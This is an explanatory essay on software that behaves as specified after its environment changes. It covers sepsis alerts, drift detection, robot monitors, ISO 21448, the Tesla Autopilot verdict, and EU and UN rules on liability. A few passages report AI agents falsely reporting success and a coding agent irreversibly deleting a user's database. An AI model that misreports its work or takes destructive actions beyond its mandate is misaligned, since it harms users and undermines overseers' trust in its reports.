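Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. The Epic model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis within six hours. Michigan's hospital raised an alert at a score of 6, according to the University of Michigan's 2021 news release *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*.

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could cope with. The committee that oversees the hospital's clinical AI had the alerts switched off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

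The letter lists the episode under "malfunction", but the model seems to have calculated its scores as before. The false assumption was that feverish patients would be as likely to have bacterial sepsis as the patients in its training data. Anyone with access to the diagnoses could have checked this assumption, so the case fits the pattern of a system running correctly in conditions its design did not account for.

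*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, alerts rose 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell 35 per cent because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The share of patients who set off an alert therefore rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

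These counts don't show that the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. The patients who remained were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts were probably correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that lacks the staff to respond, and that the usual response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis. The hospital therefore had reason to reconsider the alerts, and could do so before finding out why they had increased.

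People could do the monitoring here because the harm built up over weeks and the nurses examined patients themselves, which gave them evidence that didn't come from the model. The committee also had the authority to act on the nurses' reports, which would otherwise have changed nothing.

The hospital could have started earlier by checking a named assumption. It knew the day its first COVID-19 patient arrived, and the letter's checklist tells hospitals to ask whether a new disease has affected a model's use. Many of the other changes on that list also have a known date. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated when the data management software was replaced. A hospital can learn the date of such a replacement from its IT department, without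 a statistical test.

### Detecting a change over time

Other changes have no date, and a monitor must infer them from a run of noisy measurements. The standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates with each new measurement x:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(xₜ) / f(xₜ)]).

Here f(x) is how likely the measurement x would be under normal conditions, and g(x) is how likely it would be after the change. A measurement that fits the changed conditions better increases the sum S, and one that fits normal conditions better reduces it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

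The published sepsis figures are enough for a short example. Suppose the hospitals want to detect a rise in the share of patients with alerts from 9 to 10 per cent. If the weekly share, x, follows a bell curve of the same width around either value, the logarithm is proportional to x − 9.5, so the sum can use x − 9.5 instead. The sum stays at zero for the first four weeks of data, when the share was 9 per cent each week, and then changes as follows.

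| Week beginning (days from first COVID-19 case) | Share with alerts | Share − 9.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −28 | 10% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| −21 | 9% | −0.5 | 0 |
| −14 | 10% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| −7 | 9% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 9% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 11% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 15% | +5.5 | 7.0 |
| 21 | 21% | +11.5 | 18.5 |

With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes in the week beginning on day 21, about when Michigan paused its alerts. A threshold of 5 brings the alarm forward by one week, and a threshold of 1 by two weeks. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught the real change no sooner than a threshold of 1, and would have raised false alarms in two ordinary weeks before the pandemic. Designers usually set the average time between false alarms that they can tolerate, then accept the resulting delay in detection.

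This run makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the thresholds come from hindsight and a single hospital's figures would vary more than the total for 24. The choice of measurement also matters. In the week beginning on day 7, the number of alerts a day fell slightly, from 921 to 911, because the hospitals were emptying. Only the share of patients showed the change that early.

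The advantage over a simple weekly limit is clearest when a change is small and lasting. If the share had settled at 11 per cent, a weekly alarm set at 12 per cent would never have gone off, but the sum would have grown by 1.5 a week and passed 5 in the fourth week.

CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms if f and g are known and normal conditions are steady, but road traffic varies. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) studies software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The software's errors cluster around a low level and a high level, and shift between them as traffic changes. A threshold that suits a motorway would raise constant alarms downtown. The paper's monitor estimates which level currently applies and adjusts its threshold to match. On three driving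 datasets, it detected changes sooner than fixed versions, with fewer false alarms.

Designers often don't know g either, because they can't predict what errors an unforeseen situation will cause. In that case, Guo and Su use the normal distribution shifted upwards by the smallest amount worth detecting. This works when a change makes the errors larger, but an assumption can also fail without affecting the measurement.

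### What a detector cannot learn

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by training a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no such detector exists in general. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

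R is the error rate, A(S) is the detector that the algorithm builds from n training examples S, and the minimum is over all the detectors h that it could have chosen. With enough data, the detector's error rate must get arbitrarily close to that of the best available detector. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that might occur.

A system can't detect that it is out of envelope when it can receive the same input in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. The door lock in the care home receives the same valid password whether the owner or another resident types it. If other residents type one in 1,000 of the valid passwords it receives, the best rule is to open the door, but if they type most of them, it may be best to keep it shut. The training data can't show which rule is better because it includes only entries by owners.

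Fang and colleagues also proved a negative result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, under mild conditions on the detectors. The rough intuition is that any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show which gaps contain unfamiliar inputs. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the results to detectors that only rank inputs by how familiar they look, so adjusting the alarm threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

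Detection is learnable in some restricted settings, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable when a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, although the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Smoothly varying probabilities can also be enough, but knowing only that the two groups don't overlap is not.

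Knowing how far abnormal readings lie from normal ones helps a system classify readings it hasn't logged. Suppose the lift's log contains normal stopping distances of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.3 inches, and the engineers know that a faulty or replaced motor always gives a stopping distance more than half an inch from any normal one. The controller can then safely accept any distance within half an inch of a logged value, from 7.4 to 8.8 inches, and reject 12. Without that knowledge, the log doesn't show whether 8.15 inches is normal.

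Detectors can therefore still be useful despite the theorems, but somebody has to state what kind of departure each one is meant to detect. Fang and colleagues accordingly advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. A buyer learns very little from a claim that a product "detects out-of-distribution inputs" if the claim doesn't specify which ones.

### Robot monitors that may only be measuring time

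Tests can also overstate how well a monitor detects failures. In many robot experiments, a successful attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs until time is up. An attempt that has gone on for a long time is therefore probably a failure, and a monitor could flag it from elapsed time alone, without camera data.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published monitor called FIPER with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm once an attempt had gone on too long. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the clock flagged every failure and raised no alarm for 94.1 per cent of successes. FIPER flagged 98.3 per cent of failures but raised no alarm for only 44.1 per cent of successes. The clock's average of these two rates equalled or beat FIPER's on four of five tasks.

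To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new attempts with another robot model. Changing only the rule for when an attempt ends raised the clock's score from chance (0.5) to 0.965.

FIPER did better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, and the clock never significantly beat it there. But FIPER had only a modest advantage in early warning, which is the purpose of a monitor. Among attempts still running a quarter of the way through, its average score was 0.533 on the block-pushing task and at best 0.669 on the other tasks that Li and colleagues could score. They conclude that nobody has yet established that these monitors give useful early warning.

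*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a monitor that reads a robot model's internal features. On a stove task, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Half of its alarms came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which is long enough for software to halt an arm but not for a person to work out what is wrong. On a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six at the second cup, but it missed all four at the first.

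The test was small and contained more failures than successes. A robot at work should fail far less often. If it failed once in 100 attempts, and the monitor kept the detection and false-alarm rates it had at the stove, only about one alarm in 18 would indicate a real failure.

### When to require self-detection

A regulator or customer should require a system to detect on its own that it has left its envelope if the system can check whether the relevant assumption still holds, harm would occur before a person could react, and a safe fallback exists. An agent about to delete rented servers meets all three conditions. It can list what the command would remove, the deletion takes seconds, and it can ask its user first.

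A system needs more than a sensor to "measure" whether it has left its envelope. When its alarm sounds, an exit must be likely enough to justify using the fallback, so the requirement must limit false alarms as well as missed exits. A maker should also have to show separately that each step works. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) does this for automated trucks that leave their operating domain, with claims that the truck measures the conditions correctly, recognises the exit and carries out a safe manoeuvre. It suggests tracking how often the trucks miss snowfall, which an outsider could check.

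The fallback should not depend on the system finding out what has changed. Some agents in the experiments with altered environments noticed a problem but never diagnosed it, and an agent in that position can still stop and ask.

Requiring a system to detect the failure of an assumption it can't measure would produce only paperwork. The maker should add a sensor or redesign the system so it no longer relies on the assumption. A care home, for example, could replace passwords with something residents don't need to remember. If the maker can do neither, the operator should use the system only where a person has confirmed the assumption, and should repeat the check at intervals. Where nobody can confirm the assumption and a failure could kill someone, the system should not operate.

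If people have time to react, they can do the monitoring, as the nurses did in Michigan. The operator then has to decide who watches, which figures they see and who may switch the system off. An automatic count of alerts is still worth having because it is easy to add, but it doesn't need to be able to shut the system off.

A system with no safe fallback gains little from detecting that it is out of envelope after it is under way. It has to check while it can still stop safely, which means before descent for a lander and before lift-off for a rocket. The operator of a fleet of cars should test the fallback with every car using it at once. If that many stopped cars would block the streets, the operator should run fewer until it has a better fallback.

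## How a safety standard, a jury and European law assign responsibility

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), guides car engineers in preventing accidents in which nothing malfunctions. Courts and legislators, not the standard, decide who pays after a crash. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, a Florida jury and a United Nations forum each dealt with part of the question.

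### ISO 21448 and hazards without a malfunction

The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which covers both gaps in a system's specification and limits on its performance. If a carmaker designs automatic brakes to ignore stationary objects because most are signs and bridges, the specification has a gap, since a parked fire engine is also stationary. A camera that can't pick out a pedestrian in heavy rain has a performance limit.

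An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the industry standards association ASAM, describes this as a condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react and may lead to a hazardous event. The fire engine is the triggering condition for the brakes, and heavy rain is the triggering condition for the camera.

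In the standard's terms, a system that behaves as specified in an environment its designers did not model has a gap in its specification, and the triggering condition is whatever makes their assumption about the environment false. In the San Francisco blackout, the gap was a confirmation rule that did not account for the queue for remote help, and the triggering condition was dark traffic signals across the city. The standard fits this case loosely, because its definition covers a vehicle and the systems inside it, while the whole fleet shared the queue.

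The standard also sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely, according to *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering software company Ansys. For the automatic brakes, the groups might contain these examples.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A slower car ahead | A parked fire engine |
| Unknown | A runaway shopping trolley, which nobody tested but the brakes would handle | A lorry whose shiny side reflects the empty road, which nobody has thought of |

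Testing uncovers unknown scenarios, and redesign makes the hazardous ones safe. A maker can also exclude a known hazard from the operational design domain (ODD), for example by preventing the system from running in heavy rain.

No amount of testing can show that there are no unknown hazards left. The standard therefore has makers evaluate the remaining risk, and ASAM describes the goal as making further encounters with such hazards sufficiently unlikely. A short calculation shows how many can remain. If a car meets new hazards at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of meeting none in n kilometres is

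e^(−rn).

Suppose test cars drive 3 million kilometres without meeting a new hazard. If the true rate were one per million kilometres, the chance of that result would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so the maker can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if customers' cars together drive 50 million kilometres in a year, they could still meet almost 50 new hazards.

The calculation also assumes that customers drive on roads like the test roads, and drift can make that assumption false. The standard's contents list, published by ISO, includes a chapter on vehicles in use, which covers what makers should observe and how they should evaluate and resolve the problems they find. A maker that does all of this may still sell a car that injures someone.

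### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but the driver had to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Angulo.

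On 1 August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). The jurors held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 per cent. The award consisted of $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026). The $43 million was Tesla's third of the plaintiffs' losses, which the jury valued at $129 million.

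Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, so the car would not brake for the intersection. On that account, Autopilot followed its specification, and the override is sensible on a motorway when the driver is watching the road. Neither assumption held in Key Largo, where McGee was not watching and the road had a junction where he needed to stop. Tesla's manual reserved the steering function for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

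The case therefore raised the question of whether a system should refuse to run outside the roads it was designed for. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, had already said it should. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla held that such limits don't suit driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

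Restricting the system by road type was technically possible. A car with satellite navigation and a map can determine what kind of road it is on, and since 2017 General Motors had sold a system, Super Cruise, that worked only on mapped highways. Preventing the system from switching on is also a safe fallback, because the driver is still driving. Switching it off halfway through a journey is harder to do safely, because the driver may be looking for a phone.

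Tesla's override argument is sound about the braking. With McGee's foot on the accelerator, a car without Autopilot would have driven through the intersection too. But the argument doesn't explain why he took his eyes off the road, and he testified that he had expected Autopilot to help him if he made a mistake. If Autopilot had not been able to run on that road, he might have left the phone on the floor or reached for it anyway.

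The verdict doesn't establish that the jurors wanted such a restriction. The plaintiffs sued over Tesla's warnings as well as Autopilot's design, and Electrek reports that the jury also considered Tesla's marketing of the system. The 33 per cent figure doesn't show which of these mattered most.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in July.

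Business groups have joined the appeal on Tesla's side. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief opposing any duty to adopt "non-standard" features in cars. The groups have a point that a jury looking back at one crash may give too little weight to a feature's drawbacks for drivers on every other journey. But a feature can also be non-standard because most makers preferred not to offer it, and Super Cruise was already on the road in 2019.

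The punitive damages are a separate dispute. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This objection is weak because McGee's larger share of the blame is little evidence of how badly Tesla behaved. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which is more relevant because punitive damages are meant to punish reprehensible conduct. A Florida bill to limit such awards against makers of driving systems died in committee on 13 March, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek.

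### Europe's new liability rules for software

In the European Union, a person injured by a product has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly extends this rule to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

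Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer but information is not a product.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chat model's outdated answer would have no claim. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS would have no claim for their deleted databases either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent destroyed private family documents in iCloud might have a claim, unless they could restore the files free of charge.

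A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Meeting the maker's own specification is therefore no defence. A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses, which is close to what happened to McGee. The maker can't escape liability just by listing every danger in the manual.

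Proving the defect may be the hardest part for the claimant. A court must presume a defect when an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage, but that doesn't help when the product worked as specified. The claimant can then ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the maker may try to rebut this.

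Article 11 matters most for drift. A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That would be a strong defence for a product that was safe until its environment changed, but it fails if the defect comes from software under the maker's control, or from a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" that the maker could have supplied. A maker that can update a product still controls it, so the exception covers most connected products.

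It is unclear how far the exception extends, but the injured person has the better argument. The article doesn't limit the reason for the update, and the articles are binding while the recitals only help to interpret them. A maker could argue that legislators were thinking of hackers and not of rebuilt streets, because the recital about missing updates is mainly about cybersecurity. That recital also says that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates.

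Makers have another defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, including whatever became known while the maker still controlled the product. An unknown hazard under ISO 21448 doesn't automatically qualify for this defence, because the maker's engineers may have missed something that others could have found. Member states may remove the defence, within limits.

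The directive would have divided the damages for the Florida crash differently. Under Article 13, a court can't reduce a maker's liability to an injured person because a third party also contributed to the harm. It can reduce it if the injured person was at fault, but Benavides Leon and Angulo were only standing beside a parked car. If a court had applied the directive and found the Tesla defective, the company could have owed all of the $129 million and would have had to try to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so the total would have been lower than $243 million.

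### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm before anyone needs compensation. It assigns duties to the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

The provider defines the system's intended purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in that purpose. This comes close to a declared operating envelope. The definition also covers sales materials, so a provider can't easily advertise a system for every road and restrict it to motorways in the manual.

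The deployer has to use the system according to the instructions, monitor how it works and appoint competent people to oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that suspects a system is dangerous even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This duty fits cases of correct execution well because it doesn't depend on a malfunction.

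Article 72 gives the provider a matching duty to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* sets out. Some of the data can come from deployers. The division makes sense because each side can observe something the other can't. Michigan's nurses noticed the surge in sepsis alerts at their own hospital, while a provider with data from all its customers could have found that other hospitals had the same problem.

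The arrangement is weak when the provider leaves an assumption out of the instructions. The deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it has no particular reason to check that assumption. The supplier of Ariane 5's guidance units was in a similar position because it did not have the rocket's trajectory.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

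| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A change in the world around an exempt system doesn't trigger the duties, even when it creates as much danger as a redesign would.

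The high-risk duties also don't apply directly to cars, which have separate EU safety laws. Those laws draw heavily on vehicle rules made at the United Nations.

### UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts with similar content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

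A manufacturer has to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the January draft relied on this argument instead of a single performance figure. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

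An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 from 2020, covers systems that drive a car on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. If the system can foresee the end of the permitted road, and so of its ODD, it has to alert the driver early enough that the system could still stop the car before that point. If the driver doesn't respond, the system stops the car, normally after waiting at least 10 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 280 metres in that time.

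A driverless vehicle has no driver to alert. UN guidelines from 2024, which prepared the way for the 2026 regulations, call for such a vehicle to detect when a condition of its ODD no longer holds, anticipate foreseeable exits from the ODD and use a fallback. The regulations require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. To do so, the manufacturer would almost certainly have to show what the vehicle does at the edge of its ODD, including whether it can stop there safely.

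Like the disclosures proposed in California's proceeding after the blackout, these requirements are only as good as the list of conditions in the ODD.

### A delivery robot and a city's new kerbs

An invented accident makes the rules easier to compare. A company sells delivery robots that travel on pavements. Each robot stops at any drop of at least 6 cm, which it treats as the edge of the pavement. In 2028 a European city lowers one kerb in five to 3 cm to help wheelchair users. A robot rolls over one of the lowered kerbs into a cycle lane, where a cyclist crashes into it and loses €100,000 in earnings and medical costs. The robot met its specification, but its makers had assumed that low kerbs were very rare, which was no longer true.

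ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so the maker would have to choose to follow it. Suppose that one kerb in 10,000 used to be low, and that a robot crossing a low kerb hits a cyclist one time in 1,000. A fleet that reaches 2,000 kerbs a day would have

2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002 collisions a day,

or one in about 14 years, and the maker might accept that risk. After the city's work, one kerb in five is low, and the fleet has 0.4 collisions a day, or two every five days. The maker had known about low kerbs all along. What it needed was a count of how often its robots met them, which is the kind of observation the standard's chapter on vehicles in use is for.

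A court that followed the Florida jury's method would divide the fault. It might assign 40 per cent to the maker and 10 per cent to the city, which gave no notice of the change. The other 50 per cent would go to the delivery company, whose staff kept the fleet running after seeing two robots roll into the road that week. The table compares this split with the outcome under the Product Liability Directive, assuming national law lets the maker recover the others' shares from them.

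| | Maker pays | Delivery company pays | City pays | Cyclist goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's method | €40,000 | €50,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Florida's method, delivery company bankrupt | €40,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Directive, after recovery | €40,000 | €50,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Directive, delivery company bankrupt | €90,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €0 |

The shares are the same under Florida's method and the directive if everyone can pay. If one party can't, the cyclist bears the loss under Florida's method, while the maker bears it under the directive. The directive is also easier for the cyclist, who can claim the whole sum from the maker alone.

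If the maker could have sent out an update for lower kerbs, it probably couldn't escape liability by pointing out that its robots were safe when it sold them in 2027. It also couldn't argue that the problem was beyond the scientific knowledge of the time, because anyone could have measured the kerbs. Its position would be much better if it had supplied an update and the delivery company had not installed it, since the recitals treat that as beyond the maker's control.

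A line in the manual restricting the robots to kerbs of at least 6 cm would give the maker only limited protection. Courts take instructions into account, but a warning can't make a defective product safe, and a delivery company could hardly be expected to measure every kerb on its routes.

The same line would matter more under Article 26 of the AI Act. If the line were included, the delivery company would violate the article by sending robots onto the new streets. Without the line, the company could use the robots there until it had reason to suspect a danger, as it did once the first robot rolled into the road. It would then have to suspend the fleet and inform the maker and the authorities.

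But Article 26 may not apply to the robot. A pavement robot is probably machinery, and the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct duties. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to EU machinery law by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions it must carry over includes the maker's duty to monitor products after sale but not Article 26. If the final rules follow that list, they will require the maker, but not the delivery company, to watch for changes in the city, even though the delivery company's staff are on the streets every day.

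The UN regulation doesn't cover the robot either. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN expert groups have concluded only that delivery robots may need a category in future. A duty to stop outside the ODD would not have been enough anyway, because the robot can't recognise a low kerb with a sensor set to detect a 6 cm drop. It would need another source of information, such as the city's plans.

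These rules bind the companies that make, sell or operate the robot. The city knows months ahead which kerbs it will lower, but the rules don't require it to tell anyone.

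## What the cases share and how responsibility should be divided

In the kerb example, the city changed the environment, the robot's maker had relied on the old one, and the delivery company's staff saw the first sign of trouble. In real accidents, the facts are also spread among several parties. The table compares the six systems. Its last column is a judgement, and for some rows another layer would be almost as good a choice.

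| System | False assumption | Who or what changed the environment | Evidence of the change | What the system did next | Cheapest layer to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | The project partners, who put the unit on a faster rocket | An overflow error | Shut down both guidance units | Specification: include the new trajectory and test against it |
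| HAKUTO-R | The ground never drops far between readings | ispace, which moved the landing site | Correct laser readings | Ignored the laser | Specification: state the largest drop and compare it with the new route |
| Waymo's taxis | Remote workers answer promptly however many lights are dark | A substation fire and, before it, the growth of the fleet | Too little in any one car, plenty across the fleet | Stopped and waited | Monitoring: combine the cars' reports of dark signals |
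| Coding agent | The state file lists only duplicates | The agent, when it unpacked its user's archive | Its own command record | Deleted everything on the list | Operational control: deletion protection |
| Agents in experiments | Varies; for example, a folder is writable | The researchers | Usually an error or odd output, sometimes only a lower score | Repaired the plan, repeated it or wrongly reported success | Monitoring: test the finished work |
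| Chat models | Nothing relevant has changed since the training cutoff | Events such as a raid or a new voting deadline | None in the weights; at most a date or search results from the product | Answered from memory | Monitoring: look up a current record |

Ariane 501, HAKUTO-R and the coding agent all received evidence of the changed environment before the harm occurred, so a better detector would have helped little. The failures lay in how the systems interpreted that evidence or in what their fallbacks did. The designers of Ariane and HAKUTO-R had allowed for only one cause of a surprising signal, a broken part. They could have found this gap without testing by asking, for each alarm, what the fallback would do if the equipment were working and the environment had changed.

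The blackout and the chat models are exceptions, because nothing was measuring the assumption that failed. The experiments include both kinds of failure.

In four of the six rows, the change was also somebody's decision or action. The Ariane partners and ispace had weeks or years to ask what the old design had relied on. Nobody had that chance with the substation fire. Six cases are too few to show how common any of this is. The table may also overstate how often a system has evidence of the change, because investigators can best explain an accident when the system recorded some evidence.

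### Four principles for dividing responsibility

One principle is that whoever changed the environment is responsible for the harm. This works well for HAKUTO-R, since ispace chose the new landing site and knew when the change happened. But the principle works badly for chat models, because it would make a state legislature responsible when a chatbot gives a voting deadline that the legislature has since changed. It is reasonable only if whoever made the change could have known who was relying on the old conditions.

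Another approach holds responsible the party that knew the assumption. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal for tracing fault in AI systems, would treat a developer as knowing any risk that appeared in its system's logs or internal risk assessments. This could encourage developers to build systems that record fewer warnings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) partly addresses this problem by counting what a party ought to know. It argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions mean that anyone deploying an agent should expect such harm.

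The knowledge needed to see a danger can also be split between parties. Ariane 5's supplier knew how the unit stored its numbers, and the partners knew the trajectory, but only someone who put the two facts together could see the danger. Applying the principle then leads to two parties, each of whom knew a fact that did not reveal the danger by itself.

The least-cost principle comes from the economics of accident law. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. They liken this test to the reasoning of Franklin, who had concluded that hospitals and blood banks should be strictly liable (liable even without carelessness) when transfusions gave patients hepatitis. Hospitals can reduce this risk by choosing their supplier, whereas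 patients can hardly inspect the blood.

*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's objection that when technology and circumstances keep changing, courts lack the information to work out who could have avoided an accident at lower cost. Rizzo prefers strict liability for whoever caused the harm. The objection is strong when a court would have to estimate in advance the cost of Waymo's preparations for a blackout. It is weaker for the deleted database, because anyone could have known the cost of turning on a setting. Rizzo's alternative also requires a court to identify who caused the harm, and Grigorev, the agent and the cloud provider all contributed to the deletion.

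The remaining principle makes the party that profits pay. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who would use the doctrine of unjust enrichment to make AI companies give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, an economic analysis of accident law, makes a different argument, that a party that pays only when careless will expand a risky activity until it gains nothing more by doing so, and will ignore the accidents that happen despite its care.

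Suppose five successive groups of 100 robotaxis would earn a company $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million a year, and each group would cause $3 million of unavoidable losses to other people. The company will run all 500 cars if it pays only for losses caused by its carelessness, but it will stop at 400 if it pays for every loss, because the last group would earn $2 million and cause $3 million of losses. This argument depends on who decides the size of the activity, and profit is only a rough guide to who that is. Anthropic earned money from its coding agent, but it did not decide how many databases Grigorev let the agent access.

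### Where the principles disagree

The blackout and the deleted database produce quite different answers.

| Principle | San Francisco blackout | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the environment | The electricity utility; Waymo, by enlarging its fleet | The agent; Grigorev, who gave it the archive |
| Knew the assumption | Waymo | Grigorev knew what the old file described; the agent's record showed that it was now in place |
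| Could prevent the harm at least cost | Waymo | Grigorev for his own site; the cloud provider for all its customers |
| Profits | Waymo | Anthropic and the cloud provider; Grigorev, by a few dollars a month |

In the blackout case, only the first principle favors holding someone other than Waymo responsible. The utility may well owe compensation for the power cut, but it had no reason to know that dark traffic lights would overload a taxi company's queue. Waymo should therefore be responsible for the stranded cars.

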